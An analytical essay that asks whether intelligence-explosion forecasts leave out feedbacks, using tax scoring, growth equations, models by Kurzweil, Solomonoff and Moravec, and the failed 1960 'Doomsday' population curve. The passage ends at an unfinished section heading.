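# Is the technological singularity argument a static-analysis error?

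## What it means for a forecast to be static

In its loosest sense, the technological singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that nobody can predict the consequences. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word in this context in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped popularize it. Most of the serious argument concerns a narrower idea, the intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems improve AI systems. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes this to be the core sense of the term and distinguishes it from a strict mathematical sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

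An argument for an intelligence explosion is a forecast, and forecasts of every kind face a problem that economists know from taxes and budgets, which is that the predicted outcome may change the conditions the prediction rests on. A static forecast extends a trend while holding its causes fixed or on their old path, whereas a dynamic forecast lets the predicted quantity change its own causes. It is easy to suspect that talk of a singularity rests on a static forecast that just extends a steep curve. This suspicion is harder to pin down because the forecast that AI progress will continue at its present pace also looks static.

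### How economists use the terms

Suppose a government taxes some activity at 10 percent. The activity is worth 100, so the tax brings in 10. The government then doubles the rate to 20 percent. A static estimate leaves the base at 100 and predicts revenue of 20. But people tend to do less of what costs them more, and if the base shrinks to 80 the tax brings in 16. The static estimate has the direction right and the size wrong. With a stronger response it would miss the direction as well: if the base fell below 50, the higher rate would bring in less than the original 10. (Programmers also speak of "static analysis", meaning the checking of code without running it, which has nothing to do with this.)

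A forecast can be static in one respect and dynamic in another. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for the US Congress what proposed laws would cost, already counts responses like the shrinking base. For example, its official estimate for a higher cigarette tax allows for the resulting fall in smoking, as the Tax Policy Center explains in *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis?* But the conventional estimate holds the size of the whole economy fixed. In *Dynamic Analysis at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office*, Theresa Gullo reserves the word "dynamic" for analysis of how a law changes total output, through the supply of labour or private investment, and how that change then affects the budget. Dynamic scoring means including this feedback in the official figure. By that usage, the 16 above is still a conventional estimate.

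Two American tax laws show how much this can matter. On a conventional score, the tax cuts of 2017 would add $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. Counting extra growth lowered the figure to $1.1 trillion, according to the Tax Policy Center. For the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, economic feedbacks raised the estimated cost instead. *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, breaks down the Congressional Budget Office's figures through 2034. Stronger growth reduces deficits by $280 billion, but higher interest rates add $405 billion, for a net increase of $125 billion. The Tax Foundation, a research group, estimates that feedbacks save $1 trillion, but it leaves out how extra debt raises interest rates and slows growth. Both estimates are dynamic, and this omission is surely part of the reason they point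 in opposite directions.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving feedbacks out. Opponents of dynamic scoring argue that estimates of the feedback are too uncertain to rely on (Congressional Research Service, *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*). Gullo adds that most legislation has no significant effect on the wider economy. In *Dynamic Scoring*, Douglas Elmendorf (2015) draws on his time as director of the CBO to recommend the dynamic method for major proposals and the conventional one for minor ones. That principle seems right outside budgets too, because holding a cause fixed does little harm as long as the thing being forecast is too small to affect it.

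The general form of the worry is the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized estimating an economy's behaviour from past data and then simulating new policies as though the estimates would still hold. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed pattern in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the model Lucas uses, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level, and they produce more when prices are higher than they expected. If they expect 2 percent inflation and get 3, they mistake part of the rise for real demand, and output goes above its trend. A statistician who studies a period full of such surprises will find a stable relation between inflation and output. But if the government then aims for 3 percent permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to trend.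 The estimated relation fit the old data but can't predict the effect of the new policy, because the policy changed the expectations that produced the relation.

Lucas thought his claim was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and he praised the record of the models he was criticising. A good record of forecasting a few quarters ahead is therefore weak evidence that a model will hold once the underlying causes change.

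### Good's argument is already about feedback

With taxes and inflation, a government acts first and the economy reacts, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require an outside intervention. The statistician I. J. Good, who made the argument in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", which could then design better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

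Good's argument does not hold the cause of progress fixed. Each round of design produces the designer for the next, and the whole prediction depends on that loop. So even if the argument is wrong, it does not make the simple mistake of the person who wrote down 20 for the tax. Good let machine intelligence change the pace of design, but he did not say by how much, or what else would change with it.

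Chalmers shows that the argument depends on the strength of Good's feedback. In his version, AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₁ creates AI₂, and so on. The sequence reaches far beyond human level only if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and he grants that it may fail. For example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence might produce a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The feedback would still operate, with machines improving machines forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

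Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will to go on, and deliberate prevention. This is an explicit static assumption. It makes the argument a useful claim about what would happen if society did not react, rather than a forecast of what will happen.

### Three ways to get a feedback wrong

A forecaster can leave out a feedback that speeds growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates the danger with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone who had only the graph would have expected another plateau after the next pull. Fermi understood the reaction, and before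 the last pull, of twelve inches, he announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings. The physical process was the same as before, except that each neutron now led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron.

Yudkowsky does not offer Fermi's atomic pile as an analogy for AI, and he acknowledges that nobody understands intelligence the way Fermi understood uranium. The story shows that an abrupt change can follow a smooth trend, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is about to have one.

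The opposite mistake is to leave out a feedback that slows growth. Growth often uses up the conditions that made it possible, or provokes a reaction. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad warns that projecting past acceleration forward risks neglecting the chance that it will flatten out, as the growth of world population did. AI progress could slow, for example, because ideas get harder to find, computing power runs short, or governments step in. A forecast can include Good's loop and still be static about all of these, just as the Tax Foundation's estimate was dynamic about growth but static about interest rates.

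Forecasters can also count a feedback twice, by adding it to a past trend that already includes it. In the tax example, a neighbouring country might once have doubled the same rate and seen its revenue go from 10 to 16. A forecaster who borrows the figure of 16 and then takes off a fifth because the base will shrink gets 12.8, but the 16 already includes the effect of a shrinking base. The same mistake is easy to make with technology, because computers have long helped to make better computers. Engineers were designing chips with software during much of the long rise in chip density known as Moore's law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions that AI had helped to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks by 2016, and a more efficient way to multiply matrices by 2022. Any growth rate measured over those years already includes whatever effect this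 help had.

The trend includes AI's help with research only at its past level, though. Suppose, for illustration, that AI did 2% of the research while the trend was forming and will do 50% from now on. The trend already includes the 2%, and the forecaster should add the rest. Pointing out that the feedback was always there is a good objection to counting it twice, but it does little to rebut the claim that the feedback is getting stronger.

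A forecast can contain more than one of these mistakes, and they may partly cancel each other out. Someone who ignores both AI's contribution to research and the growing difficulty of the research could be roughly right for years.

### How strong a feedback has to be

A short equation makes the question of strength exact:

dA/dt = kAⁿ

In the equation dA/dt = kAⁿ, A is the level of technology, or of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k scales that speed, and the exponent n sets the strength of the feedback, or how much a higher level of A speeds up its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kAⁿ⁻¹. The dividing line is n = 1 because the percentage rate falls as A rises when n is below 1, stays constant when n is 1, and rises when n is above 1.

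The table shows how many years three hypothetical technologies take to reach higher levels. All three start at level 1 and at first grow by 10 percent a year (k = 0.1).

| Level reached | n = ½ | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 20.8 | 8.75 |
| 16 | 60 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 612 | 69 | 9.99 |

With n = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, which is exponential growth. With n = ½, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. With n = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. This growth is hyperbolic, and the point where the curve goes to infinity, at year ten, is a mathematical singularity.

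Better technology speeds up progress in the n = ½ column too. At level 4, A is rising twice as fast in absolute terms as at the start, but its percentage growth rate has halved. Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps to build better AI, and this is consistent with all three columns, so it cannot by itself support a forecast of runaway growth.

It is also hard to estimate n from a short record. With n = 1.1 and the same 10 percent start, the level after ten years is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth, and ordinary measurement error could hide that gap. After fifty years the level is 1,024 with n = 1.1 and 148 with exponential growth. At year one hundred the curve with n = 1.1 goes to infinity. A forecaster with ten years of good data could not tell which curve the growth was following, and could find out only by looking at its causes.

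Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity. Super-exponential growth means that the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, and in the equation above this always produces a mathematical singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a different rule, dA/dt = A log A, under which growth is super-exponential but the level is finite at every date. Starting from 2, the level passes through 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at equal intervals of time. A forecast of very fast acceleration therefore does not imply a mathematical singularity.

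### What infinity means in a model

No machine will reach infinite intelligence in year ten or any other year, because physical law rules it out, as Chalmers points out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes otherwise. When a model goes to infinity, physicists usually conclude that something it leaves out must take over before that point. The equation can hold no later than the date at which its value becomes infinite. Exponential curves also break down, typically by bending into an S-shape as they near some limit, but people find them useful until then.

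The fact that nothing grows to infinity does not refute the singularity argument, which only needs machines far more capable than people. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to the physical limit. It is harder to say how high the curve gets before it bends, and hyperbolic models predict this very poorly. In the n = 2 column, technology has improved tenfold if the equation fails at year 9, but about a thousandfold if it fails four days before year 10. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, as Thorstad reports it, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and going to infinity at 18. Nearly all the dramatic growth in such a curve comes near the end, where we should trust it least. Thorstad is right that advocates must argue for growth that lasts across many orders of magnitude, and that a good fit to the early part of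 a curve does not establish this.

That argument has to come from the causes of AI progress, and it comes down to four questions about any forecast:

1. What does it hold fixed?
2. Does the thing forecast act on what the forecaster has held fixed?
3. In which direction does it act, and how strongly?
4. Is that effect already in the data behind the trend?

Good's argument answers the second question but only partly answers the third, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its strength.

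## Extrapolating computer progress with human researchers held fixed

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, leaves out the engineers who design the chips. Extending it for decades would be a static forecast, because it assumes that the engineers will stay the same or that any changes in them won't affect the pace. Kurzweil's text is more complicated than this, although his forecasts look like the same kind of extrapolation on a larger scale.

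### What Kurzweil extrapolates

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that other forecasters project the current rate of progress forward although the rate itself keeps rising, which is close to the static mistake. He bases his own forecast on a longer trend than Moore's law. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. At least four times during that trend, one technology had reached its limits and another had replaced it. He expected the same to happen when Moore's law ended, which he thought would be by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. Three-dimensional chips or something similar would then take over.

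Kurzweil gives two feedbacks as the cause. Engineers use the tools from one round of innovation to build the next, as with computer-aided design, and as computing gets cheaper, people put more resources into improving it. He also writes this as equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

Here V is computing power per dollar, W is the stock of knowledge about building computers, N is spending on computation, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If N is constant, V grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth and uses it to explain the shrinking doubling times.

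So Kurzweil does include feedback, but his equations are static in two places. First, they leave out human researchers. The rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power in 1900 just as in 2050, so machines taking over the research does not change the curve. Second, N grows exponentially regardless of V, although Kurzweil's text presents spending as a response to cheaper computing. If spending rose in proportion to V, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and the curve would go to infinity at a finite date.

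In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil works through equations of that kind and rejects them because matter and energy seem finite and because the data so far fit a double exponential. But finite matter limits all these curves, so it is a weak reason to prefer one to another.

Kurzweil's dated predictions come from a curve fitted to the twentieth-century machines. In the 2001 essay, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. The curve implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049, so growth speeds up gradually, with no abrupt change at the human level. The dates don't account for the scientists Kurzweil imagines elsewhere in the essay, who are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's and make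 a century of progress in an hour.

Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil in person why the chart showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then becoming a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the old trend. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky warns against holding Kurzweil to an off-the-cuff reply, but Kurzweil's equations make the same assumption. When V is proportional to W, each doubling of computing power takes twice as much new knowledge as the last, but the computers also produce knowledge twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

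Yudkowsky finds such an exact match hard to believe. Minds running a million times as fast as human minds would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already put the researchers into the equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that this pace is proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. Cheaper computers then buy more artificial computer scientists, who make computers cheaper still:

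dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In these equations, c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human part set to 1. Computing power per dollar is x, which also starts at 1, and A is fixed so that x doubles every four years when c is 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c goes to infinity in under five years. If R is 0.01, buying that many machines would take a century at the starting price, but c goes to infinity in under 22 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

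Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for one human-equivalent machine cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand of them would cost $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from that point, his equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead expected a research community at least a hundred times larger. His forecast depends mostly on computing costs continuing to fall. He admitted that expecting this from technologies nobody had yet discovered was a matter of faith based on past performance.

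A simpler version of the argument leaves out spending and, for now, the time it takes to build a chip factory. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then the researchers themselves run on those computers and think at the machines' speed. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are now twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years.

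Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains why the record of Moore's law cannot rule this out. Chips might improve with calendar time or with the amount of thinking that researchers do. As long as the researchers are human and think at a constant speed, both descriptions fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only when the researchers speed up, and to choose between them a forecaster has to know something about what causes chips to improve.

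Forecasters have some reason to extrapolate computer progress over calendar time. The economist Robin Hanson distrusts abstractions that nobody has tested on familiar cases. We have decades of data on the number of transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of the next doubling, and a forecaster can get almost any answer by assuming a different difficulty curve.

The answer depends heavily on how the work needed for each doubling changes. The series of two years, one year and six months assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If ideas get harder to find, the same researchers on the same computers make much slower progress. This table gives the years per doubling when each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, twice as much, or four times as much.

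| Doubling | Same work | Twice the work | Four times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | ½ | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | ¼ | 2 | 16 |
| Total for ten doublings | just under 4 | 20 | 2,046 |

When the work doubles each time, the researchers' extra speed is just enough to keep the pace steady. This is Kurzweil's model with constant spending. When the work quadruples each time, progress slows even though the researchers get faster forever.

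The steady pace of Moore's law would favour the first column only if the number of human researchers had been constant. Since they work at a constant speed, each two-year doubling of computing power would then have taken the same work. But the number of researchers was not constant. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each new generation of processors, though he adds that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. If research effort doubled every four years while chips doubled every two, each doubling took about 41 percent more work than the last. Researchers running on their own chips would still accelerate, but the doublings would take 2 years, 1.4 years, 1 year and so on, totalling nearly seven years instead of four.

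The 2010 essay *The Curve of Capability* supports the middle column. It states that designing each generation of computers in a given time takes twice the computing power the last one took, so better computers only let the designers keep up. That would make an explosion from this loop impossible. The conclusion depends on the factor of two, but the essay offers no measurements for it. The doublings would speed up if the factor were 1.9 and slow down if it were 2.1.

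### How little feedback is enough

Researchers will not all move onto computers on one day. The roboticist Hans Moravec modelled the transition, in which people keep working at a steady pace while machines contribute more and more. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts from the assumption that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, as in the first column of the table:

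V = exp(W)

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 stands for the human contribution and V for the machines'. With the human contribution alone, V grows exponentially, as in an ordinary Moore's law. With both, V goes to infinity at a finite date. If human researchers alone would double computing power every two years, the equations imply that machines do 1 percent of the research 13 years before that date, 10 percent between six and seven years before it, and half two years before it.

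Very little of this would show in the data. When machines do 10 percent of the research, computing power doubles about every 1.8 years instead of every two. Anyone plotting computing power at that stage would see growth slightly faster than Moore's law and would have no reason, from the plot alone, to expect a break within seven years. This calculation makes the generous assumption that doublings don't get harder, but it still shows that a long, steady record is compatible with a feedback that is about to dominate.

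Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker ones. The infinity remains if V grows only as the exponential of the fourth root of W. It also remains if V is proportional to W², which Moravec suggests could happen if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers. It disappears if V is merely proportional to W, as Kurzweil assumed.

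He later returned to the gap between those last two cases. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried a rule that is barely faster than proportional:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

Like A log A, this rule gives a double exponential and no singularity. Kurzweil reaches the same rule differently in his 2005 appendix, by arguing that the value of a network grows slightly faster than its size. Squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. The rule behind Kurzweil's curve, which stays finite, can therefore differ by as little as a power of a logarithm from the rules behind Moravec's curves, which reach infinity in finite time. That difference is too small to detect in any record of computer prices.

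Such equations therefore produce infinities easily, and an infinity is weak evidence for a forecast. If dA/dt = kAⁿ with n = 1.01, and growth starts at 10 percent a year, the singularity is a thousand years away. A forecaster who predicts one within a few decades has to show that the feedback is fairly strong.

### Engineers with computers from another decade

*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing how strong the feedback is by changing only the computers and seeing how much the pace of research changes. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only 1998-level computers, or if they received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn from their design.

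Yudkowsky guessed that little would change in either case. The next doubling might take 19 months with the old computers, or 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computing power roughly a hundredfold, so his guess implies that each doubling made chip research less than 1 percent faster. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, however, chips from six doublings ahead would make their research 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky concluded that the existing loop at Intel was weak and that something else must explain Moore's law. He did not take this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because in an explosion the machines would do the thinking.

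These numbers are guesses. Yudkowsky said he did not work at Intel and invited correction. A former Intel employee named Jed, who had run an AI lab in the company's process engineering area, offered some in the comments. Jed wrote that more computing power did speed up progress, probably close to linearly, and that "the multiplier is not small". For example, the slowest electrical paths on a chip limit its speed. Engineers find these paths by simulation, and the better the simulation, the less safety margin they have to leave. A lack of computing power usually limited the quality of the simulation. Intel also could not simply substitute many old processors for one new one, because few people could write software that ran well across large numbers of them.

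When Yudkowsky asked for a rough figure, Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he separated chip design from developing the manufacturing process that makes transistors smaller. Process development needs a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not speed up, and Jed cautiously assumed that better computers would not help it at all. Because the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, the pace of Moore's law in its original sense would hardly change on that assumption. Yudkowsky had guessed something close to this, though he was far off about design.

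Other commenters objected that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that further improvements in computers speed up chip design much, and the feedback depends on that speedup. Engineers may be unable to work without computers and still gain little from faster ones, just as a writer can't work without light but doesn't write twice as fast under two lamps.

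### What the trend already contains

The strongest reply to Solomonoff, Moravec and Yudkowsky is that engineers had been using computers to design computers all along, so adding the machines' help to Moore's law counts it twice. Tim Tyler made this objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He accepted that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel, but argued that they also helped people all over the world write the software, build the monitors and fill the websites that Intel's engineers then used. On this view, the thought experiment leaves out most of the feedback loop because it changes the computers in only one company. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler extends this argument to conclude that the explosion is already under way.

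Magnus Vinding draws a more sceptical lesson in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that computers have long done calculations no human could, and that these calculations are essential for designing new tools, including computers. Superhuman abilities have therefore helped build superhuman abilities for decades, resulting in continued growth but no abrupt explosion.

Economic forecasts raise the same issue. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from a US think tank, checks a forecast in Kurzweil's 2001 essay that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021. According to FAI, Kurzweil's followers assume that productivity grows by itself and that information technology adds to that growth. FAI considers it more likely that AI and its predecessors are a major source of the existing trend.

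To calculate how much the double counting matters, let p be the fraction by which each doubling of computing power already sped up research while the trend was forming, so that p = 0.1 means 10 percent faster. If the number of researchers was constant and the doublings still took a steady two years, each doubling must have needed 1 + p times the work of the last, because research had sped up by that factor. If machines then take over all the research, so that each doubling of computing power doubles the speed of research, the doublings get shorter as long as p is below 1, and the curve goes to infinity after 4/(1 − p) years.

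| Speed-up from each doubling, already in the trend | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1% | 4.04 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 40 |
| 100% | never |

A forecaster who forgets that the trend already includes the feedback will always answer four years. If Yudkowsky's guess about Intel was right, that answer is off by about two weeks. If research as a whole responded to computing power in the nearly linear way Jed described, the mistake ruins the forecast, because the trend already includes nearly all the feedback and replacing the engineers with machines would add little. Kurzweil's equations are the extreme case. They set p at 100 percent from the beginning, so his curve runs straight through the human level.

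Growth in the number of researchers strengthens the objection. If the research staff and the help from computers each added 41 percent to the pace of research over every doubling, then each doubling needed twice the work of the last. A fully automated loop would then not accelerate at all, even though computers had provided only half of the earlier increase in pace.

The calculation treats p as constant, and the objection depends on whether it was, since the trend includes the machines' help only at its past level. Machines certainly did more of the design work over time. Jed observed that design cycles at Intel had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because growth in computing power made up for the added complexity. But this does not show that p was rising, because a machine can do nearly all the calculation in a project whose schedule still depends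 on when somebody has the next idea. A rising p would produce Kurzweil's shrinking doubling times, but so would rising spending, which is the explanation he gives. Other records look less like acceleration. Transistor density kept growing at its usual pace, and the speed of individual processors stopped following its own version of Moore's law in 2004, when engineers had better computers than ever.

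The historical trend is thus consistent with a small and steady p, and also with a larger p that growing difficulty concealed. Either way, the trend doesn't include machines that do the engineers' thinking, because there were none. Tyler and Vinding are right that the loop did not start from nothing. Vinding notes that there has been no explosion, but one would expect none while people still limit the loop's speed.

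By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI system would be more likely to improve its algorithms or spread to more of the existing hardware than to wait for a factory to make a new generation of chips. Research on algorithms doesn't need a chip factory, so p could be quite different for that research than it was at Intel in 2008.

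## World population: faster-than-exponential growth that stopped

Most hyperbolic forecasts can't be checked yet because their dates are still ahead, but world population is an exception. In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The forecast rested on a feedback loop, for which economists later developed a good theory, so it wasn't static in the obvious way.

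### The curve and the date

Biologists usually assume that animals do worse as they get more crowded, since they compete for food and predators find them more easily. Growth then slows and the curve flattens into an S. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that a species whose members can communicate might do the opposite. People form coalitions against nature, and if a bigger coalition is more effective, the growth rate should rise with the number of people. They assumed that it rises with some power of that number, which leads to this curve:

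N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

N is the population in year t, t₀ is the year when N becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. Fitting the curve to 24 published estimates, reaching back to the time of Christ, gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, k = 0.99 and K = 179 billion. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

With k so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it doubles whenever the time left halves. This is almost exactly the n = 2 case of dA/dt = kAⁿ, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

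Von Foerster and his coauthors were partly joking, as their choice of a Friday the 13th suggests, and their subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. But they also defended the extrapolation. They calculated that Napoleon, using the same formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and that in 1960 they could predict it to within about ten. These margins reflect only how closely past estimates follow the curve, not the possibility of a change in whatever had kept population on it.

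The table compares the formula with recorded population, in billions. The recorded figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For thirty years the forecast looked too low. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the forecast curve in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the growth rate had stopped following the curve much earlier. The curve implies an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the date, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968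 and then fell by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

So the acceleration had ended by about 1970, but anyone who compared only population size with the forecast would have kept confirming it for another quarter of a century, because population had started above the curve and was still growing fast enough to delay the curve's catching up. A forecast of acceleration is about the growth rate, so the growth rate is the first number to check.

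In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the date was a month away and the population was still finite. The date has since passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

### How more people led to more people

The economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have followed such a curve. In his feedback loop, more people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

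The link from people to ideas depends on a special property of ideas, which economists call nonrivalry. A farmer who uses a plough can't lend it to everyone at once, but everyone can use the idea of a plough, and inventing it costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and all of them can benefit from each one. Kremer therefore assumes that technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, P:

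(dA/dt)/A = gP

The constant g measures how inventive each person is. To link ideas to output, Kremer uses a standard production formula with a fixed amount of land. With land's share of output set at one third, which he considers generous, output is A × P^⅔ and output per person is A/P^⅓. Better technology raises output per person, and having more people on the same land lowers it.

The effect of output on population follows Thomas Malthus. Population grows when people have more than they need to get by, because more of their children survive, and shrinks when they have less. It therefore settles where output per person is at subsistence, so A/P^⅓ stays constant and P is proportional to A³. If technology improves by 1 percent, the land can support about 3 percent more people at the old standard of living.

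Population must then grow three times as fast as technology in percentage terms:

(dP/dt)/P = 3gP

The growth rate of population, (dP/dt)/P, is proportional to population, as von Foerster and his coauthors had assumed. This gives dP/dt = 3gP², so population goes to infinity at a finite date. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of how many people there were, population would only grow exponentially.

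Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. By his figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.073 percent between then and 1600, and by 2 percent in the 1960s. Across the record, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

Any two things that rise over time will look related, so Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre, followed by the Americas with 0.36 and mainland Australia with 0.03. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers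 and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. That is good evidence against the idea that technology advances by itself at the same pace everywhere, but these are only five places, and they differed in more than size. The experiment gives much weaker support for the strength of the effect than for its direction. When Kremer sets the model to match the Old World's density, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, a sixth of the recorded figure.

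### The link that broke

The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to the food available. Real populations take time to adjust, and they can only grow so fast. In his fuller model, Kremer shows how this eventually stops the acceleration.

As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to use up the gains. That happens only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up. With the numbers above, a world population that never grows by more than 2.1 percent a year can absorb technological progress of only about 0.7 percent a year. Faster progress raises the standard of living.

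At higher incomes, people have fewer children. Kremer lists some of the reasons economists have proposed: higher wages mean parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, parents invest more in each child's education, and women's time in particular becomes more valuable. This change from large to small families is the main part of the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

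The other two links held. People kept having ideas, and the ideas kept raising output, but the extra output now raised living standards instead of population. Von Foerster and his coauthors expected technology to keep pace with population, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They were right about the food but wrong to expect that people who could feed more children would have them.

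They considered that births might fall, and recommended that society aim for families of just over two children, perhaps by taxing larger ones, but they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Births have since come close to that level. Some governments, above all China's, pushed hard to lower births, but Kremer attributes the slowdown mainly to rising incomes. If he is right, the growth in technology that the loop produced also ended the loop's effect on population.

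Human biology guaranteed that the equation would break down before 2026. One year before that date, the curve requires the population to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. This limit was still far off in 1968, when growth was only 2.1 percent a year. The prediction failed decades before reaching it because of the choices parents made about having children.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

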